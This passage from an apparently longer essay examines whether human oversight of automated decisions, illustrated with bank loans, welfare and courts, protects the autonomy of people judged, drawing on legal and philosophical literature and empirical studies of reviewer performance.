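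Koulu's account applies less directly to the bank, which does not have to justify its decisions as a court must. Discretion also belongs to the official, so it does not by itself give the person affected by a decision more control over his life. It helps him if the official uses it to respond to what he tells her.

### Can the texts show what policymakers believed?

Koulu's choice between false beliefs and a hidden purpose is partly a claim about what policymakers were thinking, which her method is not designed to settle. Bacchi, in *WPR and “intentionality”*, explains that the method examines what can be said about a subject at a given time and does not try to track motives. She accepts that questions about particular policymakers and lobbyists are worth asking, but says they belong to other kinds of research. Koulu acknowledges the same limit in a footnote.

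Finding out what members of the expert group believed would require minutes, interviews or drafts. The public draft of December 2018 still treated oversight and personal autonomy separately, which suggests that the group had no settled theory of how oversight protects autonomy. The draft does not show that anyone wanted oversight for the sake of appearances.

Koulu's argument is more secure as a claim about what oversight does than about what it was intended to do. Oversight could make automated decisions acceptable even if nobody planned it that way. Showing this would require evidence about people, such as whether applicants accept a refusal more readily when they know that a human can review it. Reading policy documents can suggest that hypothesis but cannot test it.

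Different readers can also find different problems in the same policies. In *Governing AI*, Bacchi describes how Pham and Davies applied her questions to AI governance in 2024 and examined the place of "risk" in it. Koulu expected such differences and says that the EU documents contain other accounts of the problem. She also says she took it as given that human oversight often fails at repetitive monitoring, so her reading can't serve as independent evidence that it does.

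### Can oversight legitimate and protect?

Even if oversight legitimates automation, it may also protect people. A judge's signature makes a police search lawful, but requiring it also protects the householder, because some judges refuse to sign. That protection is largely why the signature deserves to give the search its authority.

Koulu's claim that oversight can legitimate decisions without controlling them is plausible only if a legitimate decision is one that people accept, rather than one they have good reason to accept. An overseer who controls nothing may lead people to accept decisions, as long as nobody looks closely, but gives a rejected applicant no good reason to accept the refusal. Koulu writes about both social expectations of fairness and the justification of decisions, and does not clearly separate the two.

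Whether an overseer protects anyone depends on his situation. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue that an effective overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A bank can help meet most of these conditions by letting the employee reverse a refusal, showing him the applicant's accounts and giving him an hour for each file, or it can undermine them by paying him by the number of files he closes. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* calls oversight a fundamental safeguard but argues for continuous, rigorous assessment of whether it works.

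The data protection authorities' guidelines against token oversight and the Court of Justice's passenger data judgment both count against the view that human oversight in Europe is chiefly for show. The expert group's checklist fits Koulu's suspicion better, because it does not cover how often overseers change a decision.

Koulu's argument implies that the popularity of human oversight among governments, companies and the public is no evidence that it protects anyone's autonomy, because an overseer can reassure people without controlling anything.

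### Later work on the human-machine divide

When the AI Act was nearly law, Koulu returned to the people left out. Koivisto, Koulu and Larsson (2024), in *User Accounts*, argue that technological terms such as "user" are transplanted into legal language and sometimes irritate it. The Act adds a new party, the "deployer" who uses a system, to the relationship between a public authority and private individuals, but citizens are largely missing from its legal concepts. In the benefits example, the official's employer is a deployer with duties, while the man in hospital does not fit neatly into any category.

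Ida Koivisto and Sebastian Schwemer also discuss the division between human and machine in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), where they argue that putting a human in the loop both reflects and reinforces it. They suspect that lawmakers trust people because human flaws are familiar, and warn that this trust can entrench bad practices and hide improvements that good automation could offer. Like Koulu, they ask what gives human intervention its legitimating effect. They still want to keep human intervention, and propose clearer legal definitions and empirical tests of when it works.

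In an abstract published by Leiden University (2026), Koivisto goes further and suggests dismantling the distinction within public administration. Digital tools, human legal work and even mindsets would all count as "legal technologies". In *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Krištofík also wants to move beyond the distinction and argues that this would protect human values more fully.

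These proposals are persuasive about ability, since being human doesn't guarantee that a tired official judges a file better than a program. They are less persuasive about responsibility. Someone who loses benefits can complain about the official, and her superiors can discipline her, but neither is possible with a program. A legal system could stop assuming that people decide better and still require a person to answer for the result.

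Some later work makes a stronger version of the legitimacy argument. In *Dis/ordering AI–Human Oversight*, Santuber, Costa Morais and Tica (2026) call oversight under the AI Act an "institutionalized fiction" that symbolises human control. They argue that overseers cannot really see what an AI system does, because it works with strings of values that only machines can read. This is too strong as a general claim, because the bank's employee can notice that a debt in the file belongs to someone else without reading the system's internal values. Santuber et al. would rather treat oversight as a form of contestation, an idea they present through an art installation.

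Goldenfein (2026), in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, doubts that oversight has a single function. The law may require a human as final decision-maker, as operator of a system or as an input to a supply chain, and each arrangement distributes power and liability differently. He sees these requirements as tools managers use to balance compliance, efficiency and liability. On this account, a bank might keep its reviewer for reasons largely unrelated to legitimacy or the applicant's autonomy, such as having someone to hold liable.

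Koulu's later work is more constructive. In *In Search of Living Law* (2024), she reads the AI Act's article on oversight as a design requirement governing what an overseer's screen looks like and what it lets him do. She points out that lawyers and designers each lack knowledge the other has, and she wants both to start with the interaction a legal process should make possible. A bank that took this advice would start with how an applicant explains her situation and how an employee answers her, then design the software around that.

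## 2020–2026: Does a human decision protect the autonomy of the person judged?

Koulu's critique concerned overseers who have little control over the machine. But even if a human has complete control and makes the decision personally, the person judged may be no freer than if software had decided.

A bank refuses business loans to anyone who has traded for less than two years and has less than €10,000 in savings. Ines and Paul apply, and the rule excludes them both. Software checks Ines's figures against the rule and sends her a refusal letter that states the rule. A clerk does the same for Paul and sends him an identical letter. Neither the software nor the clerk makes a mistake.

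The third step of the autonomy rationale holds that a human with the power to intervene removes or reduces the threat from automation. If so, Paul should end up with more self-determination than Ines. The rule, the outcome and the accuracy are the same in both cases, so any gain must come from the clerk.

### Authentic choices and real options

Whether Paul has gained anything depends on what autonomy is. In *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, the philosopher Carina Prunkl (2022) divides it into authenticity and agency. A person has authenticity when her beliefs, values and motives are her own and not the product of manipulation or another distorting influence. She has agency when she can act on them, which requires meaningful options.

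The distinction between authenticity and agency helps explain why policy documents that all invoke autonomy recommend different measures. The expert group's Guidelines warn against deception and manipulation, which threaten authenticity, while other documents call for people to keep control over decisions, which is a matter of agency. Measures against online manipulation would not help a passenger who wants to override a driverless car.

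Prunkl cites the philosopher John Christman's test for whether a desire is authentic: the person should not feel alienated from it when she reflects on it critically. Ines and Paul have each wanted a shop for years, so both presumably pass. The danger comes after the refusal, because people adapt their preferences to the options they have. After a third refusal, Paul may tell himself that he never liked the idea of running a shop, and a clerk's signature on the letter does not prevent that.

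The effect on agency is the same for Ines and Paul. Prunkl's examples of damage to agency include lost opportunities, such as when a racially biased algorithm keeps people from health care, and both applicants have lost the same opportunity. How much this matters depends on what the loan was for. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, take up Charles Taylor's comparison between restrictions on religion, which are serious, and a red traffic light, which hardly violates anyone's autonomy. Losing a loan that would change how someone earns her living is more serious than losing one for a television, but this is equally true for both applicants.

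So Paul has gained neither authenticity nor agency. Both concern what a person wants and is able to do, and neither depends on who sent the letter.

### Autonomy and other people

Relational theories of autonomy look more promising for Paul. On these theories, which feminist philosophers did much to develop, a person is autonomous partly because other people treat her as someone who can run her own life. Laitinen and Sahlgren combine this idea with others in a model that includes a person's capacity for self-determination, other people's duties towards that capacity, the respect they actually show her, her self-respect, her exercise of the capacity, and outside resources. Respect also matters in practice, because people who constantly hear that they cannot decide for themselves may come to believe it.

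Laitinen and Sahlgren hold that current AI systems cannot literally respect anyone, because they are not moral agents. If respect from others is part of autonomy and software cannot give it, Paul may have received something that Ines could not. But he received very little, because the clerk looked up two numbers and knows nothing else about him. A ruder clerk might even have insulted him, a risk Ines did not face with the software.

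Ines was also dealing with the people who run the bank. In Laitinen and Sahlgren's example, a clock ought to show the right time, but the duty to make it do so belongs to the clockmaker, not the clock. Similarly, they argue, an AI system ought not to violate anyone's autonomy, and the duties to ensure this fall on designers, users and legislators. To work out what a system ought to be like, they ask what a moral agent in its place would owe the person affected. A loan officer should not treat an applicant as incapable of managing her own affairs, so a bank should not build software that sends her this message either. The bank can therefore respect Ines, or fail to, in how it writes its rule and runs its software.

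This refutes the broadest version of the rationale, that any human decision protects the autonomy of the person judged better than the same decision by software. Relational theories still allow a narrower version, that a human decision protects Paul's autonomy when whoever makes it responds to him as a person with plans of his own.

### A clerk who gives and hears reasons

Suppose the clerk phones Paul before deciding. The clerk explains that new shops often fail in their second year, and Paul answers that he managed this shop for nine years before its owner retired. The clerk has the authority to depart from the rule and takes his answer seriously. Paul has now gained something that fits the definition of personal autonomy, because he has acted on his own reasons in a matter that shapes his life, and those reasons may change the result. Even if the clerk refuses the loan, Paul knows which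 of his reasons counted and can plan accordingly.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the American law professor Aziz Huq (2020) doubts that this is enough to justify a right. He writes about state decisions, such as those on bail and welfare, and first considers whether taking part has value apart from its effect on the outcome. Criminal defendants in the United States may represent themselves, but most have a lawyer speak for them, so he thinks the law protects the choice of a representative more than personal involvement. He adds that a defendant without legal training may find the courts as baffling as an algorithm.

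The point about lawyers is weaker than it looks, because choosing who speaks for you and telling them what you want is also a way of taking part. The point about bafflement is fair, since a phone call full of banking jargon would not help Paul much.

Huq also disputes the claim that automated decisions lack reasons, arguing that people supplied the reasons earlier, when they chose the system's purpose and its training data. Officials, by contrast, often give no reasons, for example when the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. This is a good answer to the charge that software acts arbitrarily, but it does not help an applicant like Paul, whose nine years in the shop were a reason nobody thought of in advance.

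AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada that shows how a ruling can have reasons and a human signature without a human having made the decision. The state wants an AI tool to draft rulings on contested unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and other evidence, cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. At least one human referee reviews each draft and signs it if they agree. If they disagree, they revise it and the agency investigates the discrepancy.

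The claimant gets written reasons signed by a person. Judges also sign reasons that their clerks helped draft, so signing reasons drafted by another is not objectionable in itself. But the claimant needs a referee who has considered what he said at the hearing and would change the ruling because of it. Five minutes leaves little time for that, and a busy referee has a reason to sign because disagreeing brings extra work and an investigation.

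In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) respond to the view that human decision-makers are so flawed that machines should replace them. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which the comparison between human and machine leaves out. A clerk who hears that an applicant's last business closed when her partner fell ill may see that the closure is weak evidence about her judgment. But the argument supports human decisions only when the decision-maker has time to hear such things, and neither the clerk in the original case nor a hurried referee in Nevada would have that time.

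### Individual justice and the incomputable

Defenders of human judgment often argue that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls this individual justice and argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve it. Statistical systems cannot, because they work by generalising from earlier cases. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly criticises the use of predictive algorithms in court. She argues that they draw their authority from knowledge about populations, whereas the law has drawn its authority from careful evaluation of the individual.

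The legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt connects this more closely with autonomy. As Koulu reports, she wants the law to protect "what is uncountable, incalculable or incomputable about individual persons", and she considers it vital that people can contest automated decisions about themselves. Someone who governs her own life can also change it. Suppose Ines ran up gambling debts but quit gambling last year. Her data include the debts but little about the person she has since decided to be.

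Laitinen and Sahlgren share part of this worry. They point out that recommender systems mostly track what people click on and can miss which desires people want to have, as with a smoker who would like to stop wanting cigarettes. But they reject the view that statistical decisions inherently deny people's individuality, since everyone has to generalise. In their view, a decision-maker treats someone as an individual by using information, statistical or not, that captures the morally relevant facts about her in enough detail.

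This is a strong objection to individual justice in its strict form. A clerk who never compared cases would not know what nine years of experience are worth, and the clerk's own remark that new shops often fail is a generalisation. But the clerk can ask whether it fits Paul without having a list of the facts that might make him an exception. Even this advantage is shrinking, because while a program that checks two figures cannot take in an unexpected fact, the Nevada tool works from transcripts of what people said.

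Huq finds a more limited use for individual evidence. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner is out and believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend walks past and believes it is blue because it looks blue to her. If the screen was not blue, the owner was just unlucky, but the friend should suspect a problem with her eyesight, because her belief depended on the facts of that moment. Huq accepts that evidence like the friend's matters when the state holds someone responsible for a past act in order to deter others. He sees no such need when the state makes a prediction, which is what most of the algorithms he discusses do.

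Lending decisions are also predictions, so this weakens the case for a human decision in Paul's situation and leaves a stronger case for one in, say, an accusation of benefit fraud. Huq adds that only the state has an interest in deterrence, which seems wrong from the standpoint of autonomy. A person can avoid penalties by acting differently only if they depend on what she did, rather than on the group she belongs to. Someone accused of fraud therefore has her own reason to want evidence about what she did. Software could also supply such evidence, for example by matching a payment to a bank account, so this is a better argument for requiring evidence of conduct than for requiring a human.

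### Reciprocity and legitimacy

John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, adds an argument from reciprocity between the person who decides and the person who has to live with the decision. Unlike even the most accurate software, a human judge can answer for a sentence and lives under the same laws as the person she sentences, so she could one day be tried herself.

This argument would apply even if a machine were always right and explained itself perfectly, so it comes closer than the others to a case for valuing a human decision for its own sake. It also fits a court better than a bank. Paul's clerk may need a loan some day, but when the clerk turns down Paul's application, the two are not deciding as fellow citizens how to live under a common law. Reciprocity gives Paul equal standing with the person judging him. On a relational theory, this may support his autonomy by supporting his self-respect,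 but even in court it gives him no additional control over what happens to him.

The philosopher John Danaher bases his argument on legitimacy. Koulu quotes his claim that legitimate procedures "must allow for human participation in and comprehension of those decision-making procedures". Automation limits active participation, and he thinks the resulting threat to legitimacy is difficult to accommodate or resist.

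If the person judged has to participate, the clerk must at least hear Paul. Citizens can also participate by deciding together where the authorities may use machines, and they may prefer people even when people do the work less well. Huq recounts that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective program for locating defective water pipes. The city went back to relying on human decisions and found far fewer of them. Through collective self-government, many residents got the process they wanted, but some had defective pipes for longer.

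Huq considers the argument from legitimacy, which holds that the law has a moral claim on people's allegiance only if it lets them take part as morally responsible equals. He does not find it compelling, but says he has no complete reply, since he offers no full theory of what makes a state legitimate. His scepticism about participation is therefore least secure against Danaher's argument, which starts from legitimacy. This gap does little to help Paul, because a bank does not ask for allegiance.

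### Power in the clerk's hands

The discretion that lets a clerk help Paul also gives the clerk power over him. A clerk who can waive the two-year rule after a good conversation may be just as free to enforce it because of Paul's accent. Political philosophers in the republican tradition hold that living at the mercy of someone else's will is a form of unfreedom, even when that person is kind. Ines faces a rule that other people wrote, but she can read it and plan to meet it, whereas Paul may depend on the clerk's mood. A favourable decision may also be only a favour. Huq makes this point about people who seek human review hoping for mercy, to which nobody has a right.

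Huq questions the link between human decisions and dignity on similar grounds. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, he writes, a person may have to watch a powerful stranger discuss and rank her faults, perhaps in public or with a grudge. He thinks many people would keep more of their dignity if an impersonal machine decided. Huq recognises that his view depends on how the officials behave. The opposite claim, that people feel respected when a human decides, depends on this too.

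He also gives an example of the effects of judges' discretion. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal judges no longer had to follow the national sentencing guidelines, which had worked much like a simple algorithm. Differences in sentencing between judges then grew sharply and in some places almost doubled. A defendant's sentence came to depend more on which judge heard the case, something the defendant cannot control.

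Defenders of human decisions can reply that rules are also an exercise of power, and that an applicant cannot argue for an exception when a program applies a rule that makes no sense in her case. The better remedy for arbitrary discretion is to make the clerk accountable. If the bank requires written reasons and lets someone else overturn the decision, Paul depends much less on whether the clerk likes him. The objection therefore narrows the rationale to cases where the human has discretion and the applicant can hold that human to account for using it.

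### Catherine Taylor and the better machine

The data scientist Cathy O'Neil describes the case that seems most favourable to human review. Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check that gathered data from the web wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it.

Huq accepts that cases like Taylor's raise a real problem but denies that a right to a human decision is the solution, partly because reviewers may add more errors than they remove. If only people who were refused can ask for review, wealth, education or social class may be a better predictor of who asks than the strength of the case. People whose refusals were correct, whom Huq calls the "Elizabeth Taylors", will also ask, and the reviewer has no easy way to tell them from the Catherines. When an Elizabeth succeeds, the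 money may not reach someone who needs it more.

Huq also argues that review is often pointless where the law has settled in advance which facts count. Unlike an instruction to drive reasonably, a speed limit of fifty miles an hour leaves no room for a driver's unexpected reasons. The bank's rule for Ines and Paul is similar, so if the clerk has to apply it as written, Paul's nine years of experience are irrelevant. Autonomy is therefore not a reason for human review of how such a rule is applied, except where a fact may be wrong. Taylor's problem was a wrong fact, and a person who can correct one gains something even when the rule is rigid.

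Huq thinks that correcting individual cases may delay fixing the system that produced the mistakes. He would give people an enforceable "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", with frequent audits. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* endorses a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them, and suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade.

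Most of these arguments are persuasive about a system's overall performance, but they do not show that individual autonomy is unimportant. Huq avoids the words "autonomy" and "dignity" because he thinks they are useful only after a fuller moral theory has given them content. He notes that a 2011 survey found the Supreme Court's justices using "dignity" in five different senses. His complaint is reasonable, but the phone call to Paul gives "autonomy" enough content for an argument. Even a well-calibrated system will occasionally confuse one Catherine Taylor with another person. She may be glad that such errors are rare, but she still needs a way to say that the record is not hers.

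Those who want to make the human decision a new human right also face the question of whether it would give the person judged more control over her life. Shany (2023) examines how legislators and campaigners have justified new human rights in the past, including through moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. A right to a human decision might have broad political support even if an analysis of the problem did not show that it increases her control.

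### Could people reasonably endorse the system?

In their book *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham start from the rules of the whole system. They ask whether the people subject to an algorithmic system could reasonably endorse it, given that each person has her own values and plans. The answer depends partly on how reliable the system is, how much is at stake and whether it judges people by things they are responsible for.

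The test does not require them to actually agree. Ines may hate the two-year rule because the bank used it to refuse her a loan, but still be able to see it as a fair rule for everyone. She knows what the rule is, it applies to all applicants alike, and she can meet it by trading for longer and saving more. On these assumptions, the bank respects her autonomy without employing a reviewer.

A human decision-maker can also fail the test. Suppose the bank based its refusals on a secret score that counted the debts of an applicant's neighbours. Nobody could reasonably be expected to endorse this, even if a clerk read out the score. Under this test, a human reviewer is therefore not necessary for respecting the autonomy of people who face automated decisions.

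There may still be systems that people could endorse only if they had a reviewer. Taylor's background check, used in a decision about housing, searched the web for records and mixed up different people. Few people would accept such a check on themselves without a quick way to reach someone who could correct it. Whether that has to be a human depends on the alternatives. A secure online form that let applicants remove false matches at once might serve Taylor better than an office open only on weekday mornings.

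Rubel, Castro and Pham also derive a claim to information. As Laitinen and Sahlgren describe their view, people need information to understand and evaluate their situation and to act on their own values. The claim is clearest where a system has restricted what someone can do and an explanation would reduce the damage. Ines therefore has a right to know about the two-year rule, and the software's letter already gives her that information.

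### The applicant who prefers the machine

Ines may not want a clerk to see her file. It may include payments to a psychiatrist, or the clerk may be a cousin of her former husband. Or she may just want an answer by Friday. If the bank sends every application to a clerk to protect applicants' autonomy, it overrides her wishes about her own application.

Laitinen and Sahlgren hold that even well-meaning paternalism towards adults violates their self-determination, though it can sometimes be justified. It is justified only if the person faces a substantial harm that the intervention is highly likely to prevent, the likely benefits outweigh the harms of interfering, and no less restrictive measure is available. A wrongly refused business loan may well be a substantial harm, but it is uncertain whether a clerk would be likely to prevent it. Compulsory review clearly fails the last condition, since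 the bank could offer Ines a review and let her decline it.

Her preference might not be autonomous if she is deferring to the software because she believes computers are always right. That would be a reason for the bank to tell her how often the software makes mistakes and then let her decide. Laitinen and Sahlgren also warn against treating people as if they could not judge the technology for themselves.

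The paternalism objection therefore rules out justifying compulsory review as a way to protect the autonomy of an informed adult who does not want the review. The objection does not apply to optional review, or to a review the bank carries out for the sake of other people, for example to find out whether the software discriminates. Ines could still complain that such a review invaded her privacy, but not that the bank was protecting her from herself.

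### Explanation, contestation, consent and opting out

If human review is neither necessary nor sufficient for autonomy, it has to be weighed against other protections. These protections give the applicant different kinds of control, and some depend more on human involvement than others.

An explanation helps Ines decide what to do next. If she learns from the letter that she was eight months short of the two-year limit, she can keep trading and apply again in the autumn, but she cannot plan from a score alone. A human reviewer may be of little help here, because the output of a complex model does not reveal how the model produced it. Huq notes that researchers have built software that explains the predictions of other software. But an explanation that arrives with the refusal does not let her influence that refusal, and an explanation of a rule she can never meet is not much use to her.

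A right to contest the decision gives the applicant that influence, because she decides whether to object and on what grounds. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) observe that recent American proposals focus on checking systems in advance and governing them as a whole. Kaminski and Urban call for an individual right to contest AI decisions as well, modeled on due process, the American guarantee of fair procedure.

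Only some objections need a human decision. Software can recalculate a score after Ines has corrected her savings from €900 to €9,000. But if Paul argues that nobody meant the two-year rule for people who had already managed the same shop, someone with the authority to exempt him has to decide whether the rule should apply. Even if a language model could assess his argument, the bank would have to decide whether to let it make exceptions. Huq's worry that better-off people will object more often is serious, but the bank can partly address it by making objections free, accepting them by telephone and explaining in the refusal letter how to object.

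Asking for consent gives the applicant a say, before any decision is made, in whether software may judge her at all. Its value depends on her alternatives. If every bank in the region uses the same score, she can only consent or go without a loan. Huq is pessimistic about consent because people online accept a lasting loss of privacy for a small immediate reward, and value their data differently depending on how the question is phrased. If the applicant has to tick a consent box before she can see the application form, the box adds little to her autonomy.

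An opt-out works better if the bank offers a real choice between the software and a person. Ines can have her quick, impersonal answer, and Paul can talk to someone. The right in Article 22 of the GDPR resembles this on paper. But an opt-out gives Paul control only over who decides, and he may still get the clerk who compares two figures and sends the same letter. He gains more if he can also contest the decision, because then the clerk has to answer his reasons. A bank can also undermine the choice by making people who ask for a human wait six weeks, or by treating the request as a sign that they have something to hide.

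## 2022–2026: Evidence on whether human reviewers change outcomes

An applicant gains some control when a reviewer listens to her reasons and can act on them. Researchers have mostly studied whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes, and far less is known about whether review gives the people affected a say. The third step of the autonomy rationale is that a human with the power to intervene reduces the threat to autonomy. Existing studies test this step mainly for people who lose a loan or a job through an error.

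### Ben Green's survey of 41 policies

Ben Green of the University of Michigan collected laws, guidance, court rulings and manuals from around the world for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment about a particular output, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score.

Twenty of the policies restrict "solely" automated decisions. Another fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and ten of these concern risk scores used in American criminal justice and child welfare. The other seven, including the 2019 Guidelines, require human involvement to be "meaningful". None of the seven defines the word precisely, but together they suggest that a reviewer must be able to overrule the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information.

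Green first objects that people cannot do what these policies require. An organisation can escape a rule about "solely" automated decisions by adding a human with a nominal role. Giving people discretion helps little if they use it in the wrong cases. Police in London believed matches from a live facial recognition system three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges often make the opposite mistake and override recommendations to release defendants, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Even a requirement for "meaningful" oversight is hard to meet, because explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, and training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

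One finding he cites bears directly on autonomy. In simulated cases, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations, apparently without noticing. A loan applicant may have a good reason that has little to do with her score, but an employee who has already seen the score may give that reason less weight, even though he believes he is considering the whole file.

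Green's second objection is that oversight policies legitimise flawed systems. Koulu made a similar criticism in 2020 based on the wording of EU documents, and Green supports it with cases. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, it has to be good enough for that purpose, which a judge's discretion cannot ensure.

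Human oversight also shifts blame to the people who use a system. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a plainly incorrect facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the people who sold and bought it more responsible than the officers who used it. He thinks this problem would remain even if human reviewers were reliable, since leaders could still blame them when something went wrong.

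He would still allow human review, but proposes that a public agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that any planned human review works. The agency must then publish the justification and win democratic approval before using the system. This would give citizens more control over how the state judges them. An individual benefits claimant might face a better system, but she would have no more say in her own case. The proposal fits public agencies better than banks, which do not normally ask the public to approve their credit models.

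### Experiments with lenders, recruiters and doctors

The study closest to the loan example comes from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. According to the EDPS, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) ran field experiments on hiring and lending decisions with 1,400 professionals, along with interviews and workshops. Some participants received no AI recommendations. The others received them from one of two systems, only one of which was designed to mitigate bias. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

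This suggests that the participants did not filter out discrimination, so the fairness of the result depended largely on which system the employer had bought. It does not show blind obedience, because they may well have rejected many recommendations of both kinds. The finding about company interests is worse for the autonomy rationale. As Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine suggested, the bank's employee has no duty to put the applicant first, and according to this study, professionals like him tend not to do so.

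Experiments in medicine show that wrong suggestions can mislead experts. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with classifications suggested by an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for patients described in short texts. Accuracy fell significantly when the clinicians saw a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. A bank that adds two plain sentences of reasons to each score might therefore make its employee less likely to notice a mistake.

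*Humanwashing* summarises the broadest evidence, a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with losses on decision tasks and gains on creative ones. This comparison is demanding, because a team can do better than an unaided human and still do worse than the AI alone. Adding a human reduced performance where the AI outperformed humans, but the combination helped where it did not. If this holds for lending, the accuracy argument for a human reviewer weakens as credit models improve.

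Figures from everyday practice are harder to interpret. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have deferred to the system, or its recommendations may usually have been right. Telling these apart would require knowing how often officers followed recommendations that were wrong.

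### Findings in favour of reviewers

Some reviewers catch errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff use a score that predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff overrode many erroneous scores, plausibly because they also had the report about the family.

Better working methods also help. Several experiments suggest that the joint result improves when reviewers write down their own view before seeing the machine's, although people like such systems less. People who see a system fail during training become better at spotting failures later. Explanations, though they misled the clinicians, can reduce over-reliance when the task is difficult, the explanation is simple and people have an incentive to get the answer right.

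*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* describes another promising method, in which the machine offers a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the machine decides alone. Otherwise a human chooses from the set. On certain tasks, people restricted to such sets were more accurate than people who could choose any answer.

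In lending, this method would send the employee only the cases in which the system could rule out neither approval nor refusal. If the system refused an applicant with high confidence, the employee would never see her case, even if she had information that no one had thought to collect. The bank would improve its accuracy partly by limiting what its employee could decide, so a result showing that oversight improves accuracy can also be evidence against the claim that it supports autonomy.

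### Twelve assumptions

In September 2025, the EDPS published a TechDispatch, a short briefing by its technology unit that does not state official policy. It lists twelve flawed assumptions about oversight and gives a case or a study for each.

| Flawed assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the driver died |
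| It will hand unusual cases to a human | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed serious conditions, including heart attacks |
| Automation leaves human judgment unaffected | Radiologists did worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong |
| A decision with a human supervisor is not automated | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a reoffending score that was meant to support their own decisions |
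| Operators have the authority to decide | An advisory group on England's 2020 exam algorithm had no power to change how the regulator applied it |
| Humans and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override a system that pushed the nose down, and two aircraft crashed |
| Operators have suitable means to override | Advisers in Polish job centres had too many cases and too little training, and some managers forbade overrides |
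| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose worse treatments after seeing wrong advice with a simple explanation |
| Oversight can make up for a poor system | IBM expected oncologists to catch Watson's errors, but many lacked the time or knowledge |
| Operators know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret scores for partner violence |
| Operators are able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching television on her phone when the car killed a pedestrian |
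| Operators have the right intentions | Australian welfare staff under pressure to issue debt notices sent many without proper review |

The list is useful to anyone designing a review process, but the cases were chosen as illustrations and cannot show how often each assumption fails. Some are also very different from the situation of a bank employee with a week to read a file, though the Polish case is much closer. Advisers there could move a job seeker into a category with more support, but the chance that they would depended on their workload and on whether their managers feared questions from higher authorities.

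Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported. Staff could in theory stop a mistaken debt notice, but management rewarded volume. Formal authority is therefore a poor measure of how much reviewers protect people, especially when their targets depend on leaving the machine's decisions alone.

The EDPS concludes from such cases that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the decision is automated and treat the system accordingly. The bank could then no longer cite its employee's signature as proof that a human had decided, but someone would still have to check whether he had.

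### Humanwashing

In *Humanwashing* (2026), Ben Wilson and colleagues criticise the phrase "human in the loop". They use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language about human involvement that presents a system as favourably as possible without disclosing its drawbacks.

They trace the phrase "human in the loop" to control engineering, where a sensor sends information to a controller, the controller sends instructions to a motor, and the sensor measures the effect. A person can join this circuit and steer. Being "kept in the loop" by a colleague is a much weaker role, since it only means receiving information, usually without having to act on it. When a bank advertises a human in the loop, customers may imagine someone steering, while the employee only gets a weekly list of refusals. Lending decisions also lack the circuit's feedback, because a refusal goes to the applicant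 and does not routinely come back as a new measurement.

Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. If there is no evident effect, they suspect humanwashing. Their suspicion is sensible, but this is an imperfect test because the system may have made no mistakes for the reviewer to correct, and a reviewer who changes many decisions may be making them worse.

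Other research suggests that organisations might want the label because it can increase trust. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, cites an online experiment by Naomi Aoki (2021) as evidence that telling people about a human in the loop raises their initial trust in an AI system. This supports Koulu's claim that a human's presence can make automation more acceptable, which she could not test by reading policy documents. However, the experiment concerns trust, and people may trust a system without regarding its decisions as legitimate.

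The criticism also directly concerns the autonomy of decision subjects. Wilson and colleagues remark that people rarely describe these subjects as "in the loop". The phrase covers the bank's employee but not the applicant, whose plans depend on the result.

### An invented example: 1,000 refusals

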